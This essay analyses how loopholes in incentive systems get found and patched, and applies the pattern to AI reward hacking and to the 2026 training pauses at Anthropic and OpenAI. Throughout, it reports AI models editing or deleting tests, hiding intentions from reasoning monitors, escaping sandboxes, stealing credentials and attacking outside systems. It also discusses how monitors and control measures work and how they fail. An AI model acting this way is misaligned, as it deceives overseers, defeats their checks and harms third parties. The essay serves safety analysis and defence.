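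The share was higher in 2022. Stone (2022), a member of the team, reported that by 15 June of that year, at least 9 of the 18 zero-days detected were variants of flaws that software makers had already patched. She estimated that more thorough patching and testing could have prevented at least half of the 18. For the full year, Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* counted 17 variants among 41 zero-days. More than a fifth of the 41 were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021, so defenders didn't always repair a flaw completely even after they had seen and studied an attack that used it.

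In the formula K/(1 − q), q is the fraction of all repairs that deal with loopholes opened by earlier repairs. If Google's figure for 2022 were typical, q would be about 0.41, and a system with 20 loopholes would need about 34 repairs. But the failure rate across all patches is probably much lower, because Google counted only flaws that attackers used. A patch that closes a flaw completely doesn't appear in the count, and most patched flaws never attract an attacker. Many of the variants also existed before the earlier patches, which missed them rather than created them, though the operator has to make another repair either way.

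Even a complete patch may not last. In another post, Stone (2022) traces a flaw that the software's maker fully patched in 2013. The flaw later returned as people kept changing the surrounding code, and attackers were using it by 2022.

The American spectrum auctions are a better example of a patch that worked. The FCC's new bidding software stopped bidders from sending coded numbers at all, whereas a ban on particular codes would have left them free to invent others. However, the large number of bidders may have made this signaling easier to prevent.

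### Why participants move to the next loophole

The economist Edward Kane, writing in the late 1970s and early 1980s, used the term "regulatory dialectic" for a cycle in which a regulator imposes a rule, banks find a way round it, and the regulator responds with another rule. From the 1930s, for example, American law capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits. When market rates rose well above the caps, banks attracted savers with gifts and with new kinds of account that the caps did not cover. Kane argued that banks adapt faster than regulators (in the arithmetic above, T is short and R is long) because banks profit directly from each new method, while regulators have to work through politics and procedure.

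One objection to Kane's cycle is that a regulator can end it by removing whatever makes avoidance profitable. Congress did this in 1980 when it voted to phase out the caps on deposit interest that banks had been avoiding. Even a rule with a loophole can change behaviour if the loophole is a poor substitute for what the rule bans. A saver would rather have $20 in interest than a $20 toaster, so banks that could offer only toasters attracted less money than they would have with higher rates. Kane's cycle is also vague enough to fit almost any history of rules and responses, and it does not predict how long a round will take.

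Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a similar argument about a single AI system. He called it the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. If designers forbid an optimizer's best strategy without changing its goal, it will use the next best one, which often closely resembles the forbidden one.

Suppose a model can earn 100 points by deleting the tests that check its work, 98 by editing them, 95 by copying the answers and 60 by doing the task honestly. If the designers ban deleting the tests, the model edits them, and if they then ban editing, it copies the answers. Honest work becomes the best choice only after the designers block every strategy worth more than 60 points. This is harder with a more capable model because it can find more of those strategies.

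The pattern has appeared in several experiments. Many of SocioHack's new rules banned the visible form of a plan but left its profit intact, and Eurisko won under new rules with nearly the opposite fleet. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, gives further examples from AI agents. When the developers of a Qwen model blocked certain ways of fetching code from the website GitHub, its agents tried other commands. After OpenAI patched an exploit, its models found another route within days, and in July 2026 they broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

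The main objection to Yudkowsky's argument is that it treats the optimizer's goal as fixed. Training can change what a model tends to do, and a penalty for one kind of cheating may make other kinds less likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports evidence that adding training tasks designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking. Designers can also change the payoffs instead of banning strategies one at a time. Northern Ireland could have made every way of wasting heat unprofitable by paying a lower rate for heat beyond a certain amount.

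Penalties can also backfire. Rogero notes that when developers trained a model partly on feedback from monitors that read its written reasoning, the model could learn to hide its intentions and keep hacking. In terms of the argument, training had made open cheating less rewarding, and concealed cheating was the nearest strategy left.

### The pauses at AI laboratories in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both tried versions of pause-and-patch on their own training in 2026. Reinforcement learning takes place in environments, each with a task, the tools the model may use and a grader. A large run uses many environments, any of which may have a loophole.

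| Laboratory and time | What it stopped or undid | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | discarded recent training of one model | three days of training |
| Anthropic, April | changes to its training environments | about a month |
| Anthropic, summer | higher-risk training environments, some security tests | several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, summer | RL on its latest models intended for release | two weeks; its largest planned run still on hold on 18 August |

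In February, Anthropic noticed that its model Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. The model had apparently learned this habit in environments that did mention a reviewer. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats to its answers. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from before these habits appeared, changed the environments and resumed training. The repair set training back three days.

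A rollback removes what the model has learned, but repairing the grader alone may not. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, for example, when the researchers restored the flawed grader, the model resumed hacking far faster than it had first learned to. A commenter on *Is Mythos good at cyber*, an online discussion of Anthropic's training, also favours restarting a run on repaired environments. The commenter argues that training a model only against the cheating a monitor detects could indirectly teach it to evade the monitor.

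The longer developers take to notice the problem, the more training a rollback discards. If Anthropic had taken two months to spot the same habits, it would have had to discard two months of training or keep a model that had learned them.

By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than staff could check them and filter out or fix the problems. An automated system flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag. Anthropic also discovered that some of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it was thinking. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software behind them.

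During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It reinstated them only after they were repaired and passed a new review. The share with usable loopholes was presumably smaller, since a broken task may offer no way to collect the reward.

A freeze can succeed where steady repair fails because it stops new flaws from arriving. Suppose a company adds 100 environments a week, ten of them flawed, and its staff can repair eight a week. The backlog grows by two every week until the company stops adding environments or hires more people to check them. During a month-long freeze, the company gets no new training material, and the people who build environments have to test and fix existing ones instead.

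The freeze did not catch every flawed environment. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer, and that other flawed environments had escaped detection. In the same month, the company began a separate security effort. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. That effort largely overlooked the tests that outside companies ran on Anthropic's models. In several of those tests, a supposedly sealed environment was connected to the internet, and Claude models broke into real systems.

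After disclosing the first of these incidents in July, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, along with some security tests. It told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*) that it wanted time to strengthen its isolated test environments and set up real-time monitoring. For the security tests, it built a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It built a similar monitor for training, modified to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. Most training had resumed by the end of August.

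These measures limit what a misbehaving model can do, but they don't remove its tendency to misbehave. In a later assessment, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for the models' behaviour. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks better training environments may explain part of the improvement, so the repairs may have helped, but the behaviour was still common.

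The assessment also shows how hard it can be to notice a problem. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Its new real-time monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests. But a separate monitor that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the worst incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning contained a persuasive argument that it was in a simulation.

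**OpenAI's pause** was only partly a response to a loophole. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for it: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, could reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level, and the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

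During the two weeks, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems and tested it with simulated attacks. It also extended its monitoring, which had focused on internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs and had missed some runs in which models used tools. The new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Unlike the two weeks of lost training, this increase is permanent. OpenAI also reported long delays to its research, and many of Astra's workloads were still paused in August while staff moved them to more secure systems.

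OpenAI also made small pauses part of its normal procedure. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. This could keep losses low when the monitors work, but a loophole that triggers no alert can last as long as before.

In Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the two companies' pauses a good first step. But he said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing, and that slowing down should follow predictable rules that others can verify rather than case-by-case decisions.

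### Can repairing the environments be enough?

Researchers disagree about how far repairs can go. The best evidence for repairs comes from *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, in which Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials, and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made unauthorised attacks. If flawed environments cause such a large change, repairing them should prevent a good deal of harm.

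However, the experiment used an extremely high share of hackable environments. It does not show what happens when only 1 percent of a model's training environments are hackable, which is closer to what an operator faces after repairs. The researchers consider the experiment a plausible model of a training run without Anthropic's usual efforts to prevent reward hacking, but such a run would also include many sound environments.

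Qi and colleagues do not expect repairs to be enough. They write that reward hacking is very hard to eliminate from large-scale RL and will probably get harder as models become more capable. They recommend testing the environments, monitoring transcripts, and inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is allowed. The aim is for a model that hacks to learn that it was following instructions rather than that it should cheat whenever it can. Rogero reports that inoculation prompting reduces the harm but has known gaps, and that its inventors recommend it only alongside other defences.

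Telling models not to cheat has done much less. Rogero cites a 2025 test by METR in which a model reward hacked in 80 percent of attempts. The rate was 70 percent when the prompt included "Please do not reward hack" and 95 percent when it asked the model to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended.

Rogero also reports broad agreement that harder-to-exploit environments reduce reward hacking, but argues that developers usually can't prevent every form of it. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 environments are flawed, and reviewers repair 90 of those. The model can still learn to hack in the remaining ten, whose flaws were the hardest for reviewers to see, and training will reinforce whatever works there. A more capable model may also find loopholes in some of the 900 environments that everyone thought were sound, so the number of loopholes that models can exploit can grow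 even if no environment changes.

A company may also struggle to tell whether its repairs were enough. The model that Qi and colleagues trained appeared to behave well in tests that had no clear grader or no harmful way to earn a high reward. One of the researchers said it was very hard to tell from ordinary tests of a model's behaviour that anything was wrong.

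## What should be expected when a stronger optimizer is given a reward?

An operator who can't tell whether a repair has worked needs some idea of how soon participants will find the next loophole. The table below groups the dated cases by type of system. It leaves out the Barbados own goal and the security companies' time-to-exploit figures because neither is timed from a launch.

| Type of system | Interval measured | Range | Cases | How good are the dates? |
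|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | launch to first known use | 151 days; nearly 6 years for a second loophole | 1 game | days known for the first, but small wins went unrecorded |
| Contests | launch or start of search to first use | 3 to 243 days | 3 | good |
| Rule changes in games | final rules or release to first use | same day to about a week | 3 | two from participants' accounts, one upper limit |
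| Public markets, auctions and subsidies | start to first known gaming | about 3 months to 3 years | 5 | months at best, several upper limits |
| Blockchain services | launch or deployment to first exploit | 0.1 days to about 4½ years | 7 | mostly good |
| Ordinary software | release to first reported flaw | 1 day to over 3 years, median 110 days | 700 releases | good for reports; private finds unknown |
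| Leaderboards and benchmarks | launch to discovery of the gaming | about 9 months to 2 years | 3 | months at best; first use came earlier |
| AI models in training | start of training to onset | 11 to 478 steps | over a dozen settings | exact, but mostly planted flaws; some runs never reached onset |

Only software and AI training have enough data for a rough estimate of time. The software sample is large and wasn't selected for dramatic cases, so 110 days is a usable median for releases in which someone eventually reports a flaw. For training, the simulator built by Deng and colleagues gives a usable estimate for known hacks. It ranked training recipes by when hacking began more accurately than five real runs of each recipe did (rank correlation of 0.85 versus 0.67).

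The dates for the seven blockchain cases are among the best, but those cases are in the table because somebody exploited them. Three rule changes in games are too few for a median, but players exploited all three within about a week, which is reason enough to have staff on duty when a new rule goes live. The other classes have either too few cases or dates that are too vague.

### A forecast for an invented task market

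Suppose a company opens a market where AI agents correct customers' database records for $2 a job. Anyone may connect an agent, and a program checks each job and pays immediately. A loophole would be any way of getting the checker to approve a record that the agent hasn't corrected.

The forecast starts from 110 days, the figure for ordinary software. Software is a looser match than benchmarks or game economies, but it is much better documented, and the checker is also a new program that outsiders have to learn. Benchmarks look like the closest class because they also mark agents' work automatically, but their dates show when somebody noticed the gaming, which may be later than when it began. Game economies have a similar repeatable reward but only three dated rule changes.

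That figure comes from people's searches, so it needs two adjustments. If each attempt has a constant chance of success, the new median is

T = 110 days / (a × s),

where a is how many times more attempts the agents make per day, and s is how many times more likely each attempt is to succeed.

Nobody recorded how many attempts people made on those software releases, so the value of *a* is a guess. Suppose people made 50 serious attempts a day. The company expects agents to submit 50,000 jobs a day, and perhaps 1 percent will do something unusual enough to test the checker. That makes 500 attempts a day, so *a* is 10 and the median falls to 11 days. If each attempt is also three times as likely to succeed, the median is 3.7 days.

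| Assumption changed | Median time to discovery |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7 days |
| People made 5 attempts a day, not 50 | 9 hours |
| People made 500 attempts a day, not 50 | 37 days |
| Agents are no more skilled than people | 11 days |
| Agents' attempts are 30 times as likely to succeed | 9 hours |
| Start from one year, as for benchmarks | 12 days |
| Start from one day, as for game updates | 48 minutes |

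Changing two assumptions at once widens the range further. With 5 human attempts a day and a skill factor of 30, the median is 53 minutes. With 500 human attempts a day and no difference in skill, it is 110 days. These medians differ by a factor of 3,000, so the 3.7-day figure is far too uncertain to use as a prediction.

A first audit after 30 days would come later than the median forecast discovery time in all but one row of the table. In the central case, there is a 10 percent chance of discovery within about 13 hours, so the company should have a repair process ready on the first day. These estimates assume that the checker has a loophole the agents can find.

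### Are human discovery times an upper bound?

If people found a loophole in 151 days, it seems that a stronger optimizer should need no longer. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. People found a loophole in some system within a time T.
2. The stronger optimizer can carry out every step of their search at least as fast.
3. It makes attempts of that kind at least as often as they did.
4. It has the same access, money and feedback.
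5. The system it faces is no harder to exploit than theirs was.

If all five hold, the optimizer should take no longer than T on average, though it could still be slower in a single case. For example, if both hazard rates are constant and the optimizer's is ten times the human rate, it would take longer than people about one time in eleven.

The first premise is easy to document, and overstating T loosens the bound but doesn't make it false. The second premise is becoming safer to assume as models improve. For example, James Harvey and Gerald Selbee each worked out that roll-down lotteries could be profitable, using arithmetic that any current model can do.

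The third premise can fail even for a very capable model. Anthropic's model improved the attack on weakened AES only after a researcher kept asking, and EleutherAI's models barely learned to hack unless told to look for hacks.

Limited access can slow the use of a loophole even when it is found quickly. Lottery rules banned computer-generated betting slips, so Harvey's group filled them in by hand, according to The Tech. Processing 10,000 tickets could occupy a shop's terminal for several hours. A model that spotted the roll-down in a second would still have needed people to do that work. In an online task market, however, an agent can repeat a successful trick as fast as the market accepts jobs.

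The fifth premise is the easiest to break, because designers can learn from earlier cases and test their rules with the same models that participants use. The time humans took to find a loophole is therefore a reasonable bound for the same system or a copy of it, but not for one that somebody has made harder to exploit.

When the operator of an open market admits AI agents, people can still take part, so the agents add to the search for loopholes without replacing anyone. The total hazard of someone finding a loophole is then at least as high as it was with people alone, unless the agents drive people out of the market or their arrival makes the operator more careful.

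The record may over-represent fast cases. Suppose people would exploit 40 of 100 similar systems within five years, with a median of 110 days among those 40. The median for all 100 would then be more than five years, so a stronger optimizer could be faster than people on every system and still need years for a typical one. This bias doesn't change the expectation that a stronger optimizer will find loopholes sooner than people, but it means 110 days is not the right upper bound for a system chosen at random.

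Another objection is that training can reinforce only behaviour that a model sometimes tries. This is a good reason to doubt the third premise for exploits that require several unusual actions. Suppose an exploit requires three such actions and a model takes each 1 percent of the time. The full sequence then appears once in a million rollouts, or about once in 3,900 training steps of 256 rollouts. If a stronger model takes each action 10 percent of the time, the sequence appears about once every four training steps. A moderate change in what the model tends to try can therefore let training quickly find a loophole it would otherwise probably miss.

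Liu and colleagues tried to slow this process on three sets of real rules. Their most effective method made the model's attempts less varied, which cut the share of known loopholes it found from 70 to 57 percent. They also trained four other models on all 32 real sets, and each found between 46 and 52 percent. These models were probably all trained on text describing many of the loopholes, so the results may be a weaker guide to loopholes that nobody has described.

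Even if developers log every action and can roll a model back, fast discovery of loopholes still matters, because logs help only if somebody knows what to look for. In EVE Online's starbase exploit, the database held the state of every reactor. CCP Lilith explains that once CCP's programmers understood the bug, they wrote a query to list every reactor recorded as producing output without any input. By then, players had been using the bug for years. Similarly, Anthropic did not notice until late in training that its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to reward hack.

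A rollback also can't undo effects outside the system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that escaped its isolated environment and posted its results to a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI soon withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. This leak did little harm, but stolen passwords would have been just as hard to take back.

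### Can developers learn from deployment?

OpenAI's main argument for releasing models in stages is that nobody can foresee every failure. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published by March 2025, OpenAI says it once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap. Developers would then have had to get that one moment right, so it made sense to treat early models with great caution. The company now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, so developers can learn from each one to make the next safer, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

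OpenAI also cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that some future models may be too risky for general release. The company might then test them in secure settings or limit them to trusted users. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the post for still subtly favouring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If such evidence appears only when participants exploit a system, a developer who waits for it cannot prevent the first loss.

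The model that posted to the contest is one of the better examples in OpenAI's favour. It could work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI at first let only its own staff use it, under monitoring. When its environment blocked an action, it often kept looking for a way round, whereas earlier models had stopped. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions.

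OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion. This is good evidence for letting a few people use a model under close watch, but weaker evidence for wide release, because the company could find and stop the problem only while the deployment was small.

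Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this process fails in the cases that matter most. If it works for AI, he expects humanity to survive anyway, so he thinks safety work should concentrate on the situations where it fails. Two familiar examples are a sudden jump in a model's abilities and a model that behaves well in order to deceive its developers.

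Wentworth adds three more:

- **Hidden problems.** A software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, and customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks that training models on human approval has the same effect, because it rewards mistakes that people overlook.
- **Not knowing what to look for.** Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test could not have shown what decades of widespread use would do to people's health.
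- **Goals that trial and error can't measure.** One can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice. It is much harder to test whether a message helped Bob decide if he should.

Organisations have always hidden problems and survived. Wentworth's answer is that twentieth-century technology made it hard for any mistake to wipe out humanity.

Max Harms, who also works on AI safety, replied in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) that a very cautious team trying to improve an AI that mostly accepts correction would probably fail, but might not. He makes rough guesses of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75 for the chances of getting past three obstacles, which multiply to about an 11 percent chance of success. He compares the AI to an algebra student. No test proves that the student understands, but each new kind of test the student passes is some evidence. Wentworth answered that training selects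 for how a model's output looks to people, which may reveal little about the reasoning behind it. He thinks people who rely on such indirect evidence usually turn out to be measuring something other than what they intended.

Both sides agree that developers can fix problems they can see, but they disagree about how often a serious problem will be noticed while it is still easy to fix. The history of incentive systems partly supports Wentworth, since lottery managers and subsidy officials saw the results of gaming and mistook them for success. But those operators had years to discover their mistake because the losses were bearable. A developer can take the same risk only if the worst thing a model could do before anyone notices is also bearable.

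### Precautions before launch

An operator can search for loopholes before the participants do. Liu and colleagues suggest doing this by training models against proposed regulations and having human experts check the results. Their best method missed about four in ten of the loopholes that lawmakers later closed. Asking the trained model to criticise its own plans works less well, since it flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes it had found.

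For the task market, suppose the company's own agents make 10,000 attempts and find no loophole. By the rule of three, the chance of success per attempt is probably below 3 in 10,000. At 500 attempts a day, participants should need at least 6.7 days on average to find one. But this holds only if their agents are no better than the company's. OpenAI's long-running model took an hour to find a weakness in its environment, while earlier models stopped without finding it, so a test with only the earlier models would have missed it.

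Anthropic now asks outside testers to let a model attack its test environment before they evaluate it. The model reads the configuration, then tries to escape, under close supervision and with no internet access. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when a task has none. Operators can't test with a model that doesn't exist yet, so they need to repeat this test whenever a stronger one comes out.

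Caps limit the loss from a loophole that testing misses. According to the Office of the State Treasurer, Massachusetts ended the syndicates' betting on Cash WinFall when it stopped waiving the sales limit and cut that limit from $5,000 to $2,500 per terminal per day. At $2 a ticket, the lower limit allowed 1,250 tickets per terminal, so the Michigan group would have needed 250 terminals to buy its usual 312,000 or so tickets in one day. A cap fails if the operator waives it for good customers or if one participant can open many accounts. In the task market, a limit of $100 a day per account would still let somebody with 1,000 accounts take $100,000 a day, so the company should also limit the total it pays out.

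Delayed payment gives the operator a chance to cancel a reward. CCP Games could take back the profit from EVE Online's loyalty-point exploit because much of it was still inside the game. A delay works only if somebody notices the problem before the payment is made, and honest participants also have to wait for their money.

A delay imposed by the operator is also more dependable than one that attackers happen to leave. *SoK* suggests that attackers left a gap before many blockchain thefts because no tool could yet use it to stop them. If such tools became common, attackers could deploy their contract and steal the money in a single transaction.

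Raising the stakes in stages, as OpenAI did by starting with limited internal access, exposes some failures while losses are small. However, a first stage with no exploits may mean only that nobody looked for them. Sun and colleagues found that over 55 percent of the flawed contracts in their sample had been involved in five transactions or fewer. If a loophole in the task market would pay $100 in the first stage and $10,000 in the third, somebody whose search would cost $1,000 has no reason to start early, and somebody who has already found the loophole has good reason to wait. The operator can partly correct for this by offering first-stage testers a bounty as large as the later prize.

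An expiry date limits how long an unnoticed loophole can last. If Massachusetts had licensed Cash WinFall for one year, the game would have ended about seven months after the first known use of the loophole, instead of nearly seven years. Northern Ireland, by contrast, promised 20 years of payments. But participants can rush to collect before a deadline, as they did when Northern Ireland announced lower payments for new boilers. The operator may also renew the system with the same flaw, so expiry helps only if the operator reviews the system again before each renewal.

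An operator can keep a second measure that doesn't affect anyone's reward. In the task market, staff could check a random sample of approved jobs by hand. If 10 percent of approvals are false, a sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one. If only 1 percent are false, the chance is 26 percent, and the company would need a sample of about 300 for a 95 percent chance.

How visible an exploit was in CCP's records depended on the measure. A chart of all loyalty points earned in 2012 has an enormous spike for the two weeks of heavy exploitation. The starbase exploit was much harder to see in the overall market figures, because trade in the affected materials was growing quickly anyway and the exploiters' profit was only about 0.7 percent of a year's trade in the game. The effect was clear when CCP later looked at individual materials and at the ten biggest exploiters' share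 of the trade.

The second measure stops being independent once it affects the reward, since a model may then learn to hide its hacking from the monitor. Developers who keep the monitor's output out of the reward can still end up choosing a model whose hacking it can't detect, if they discard every run it flags and restart until one passes.
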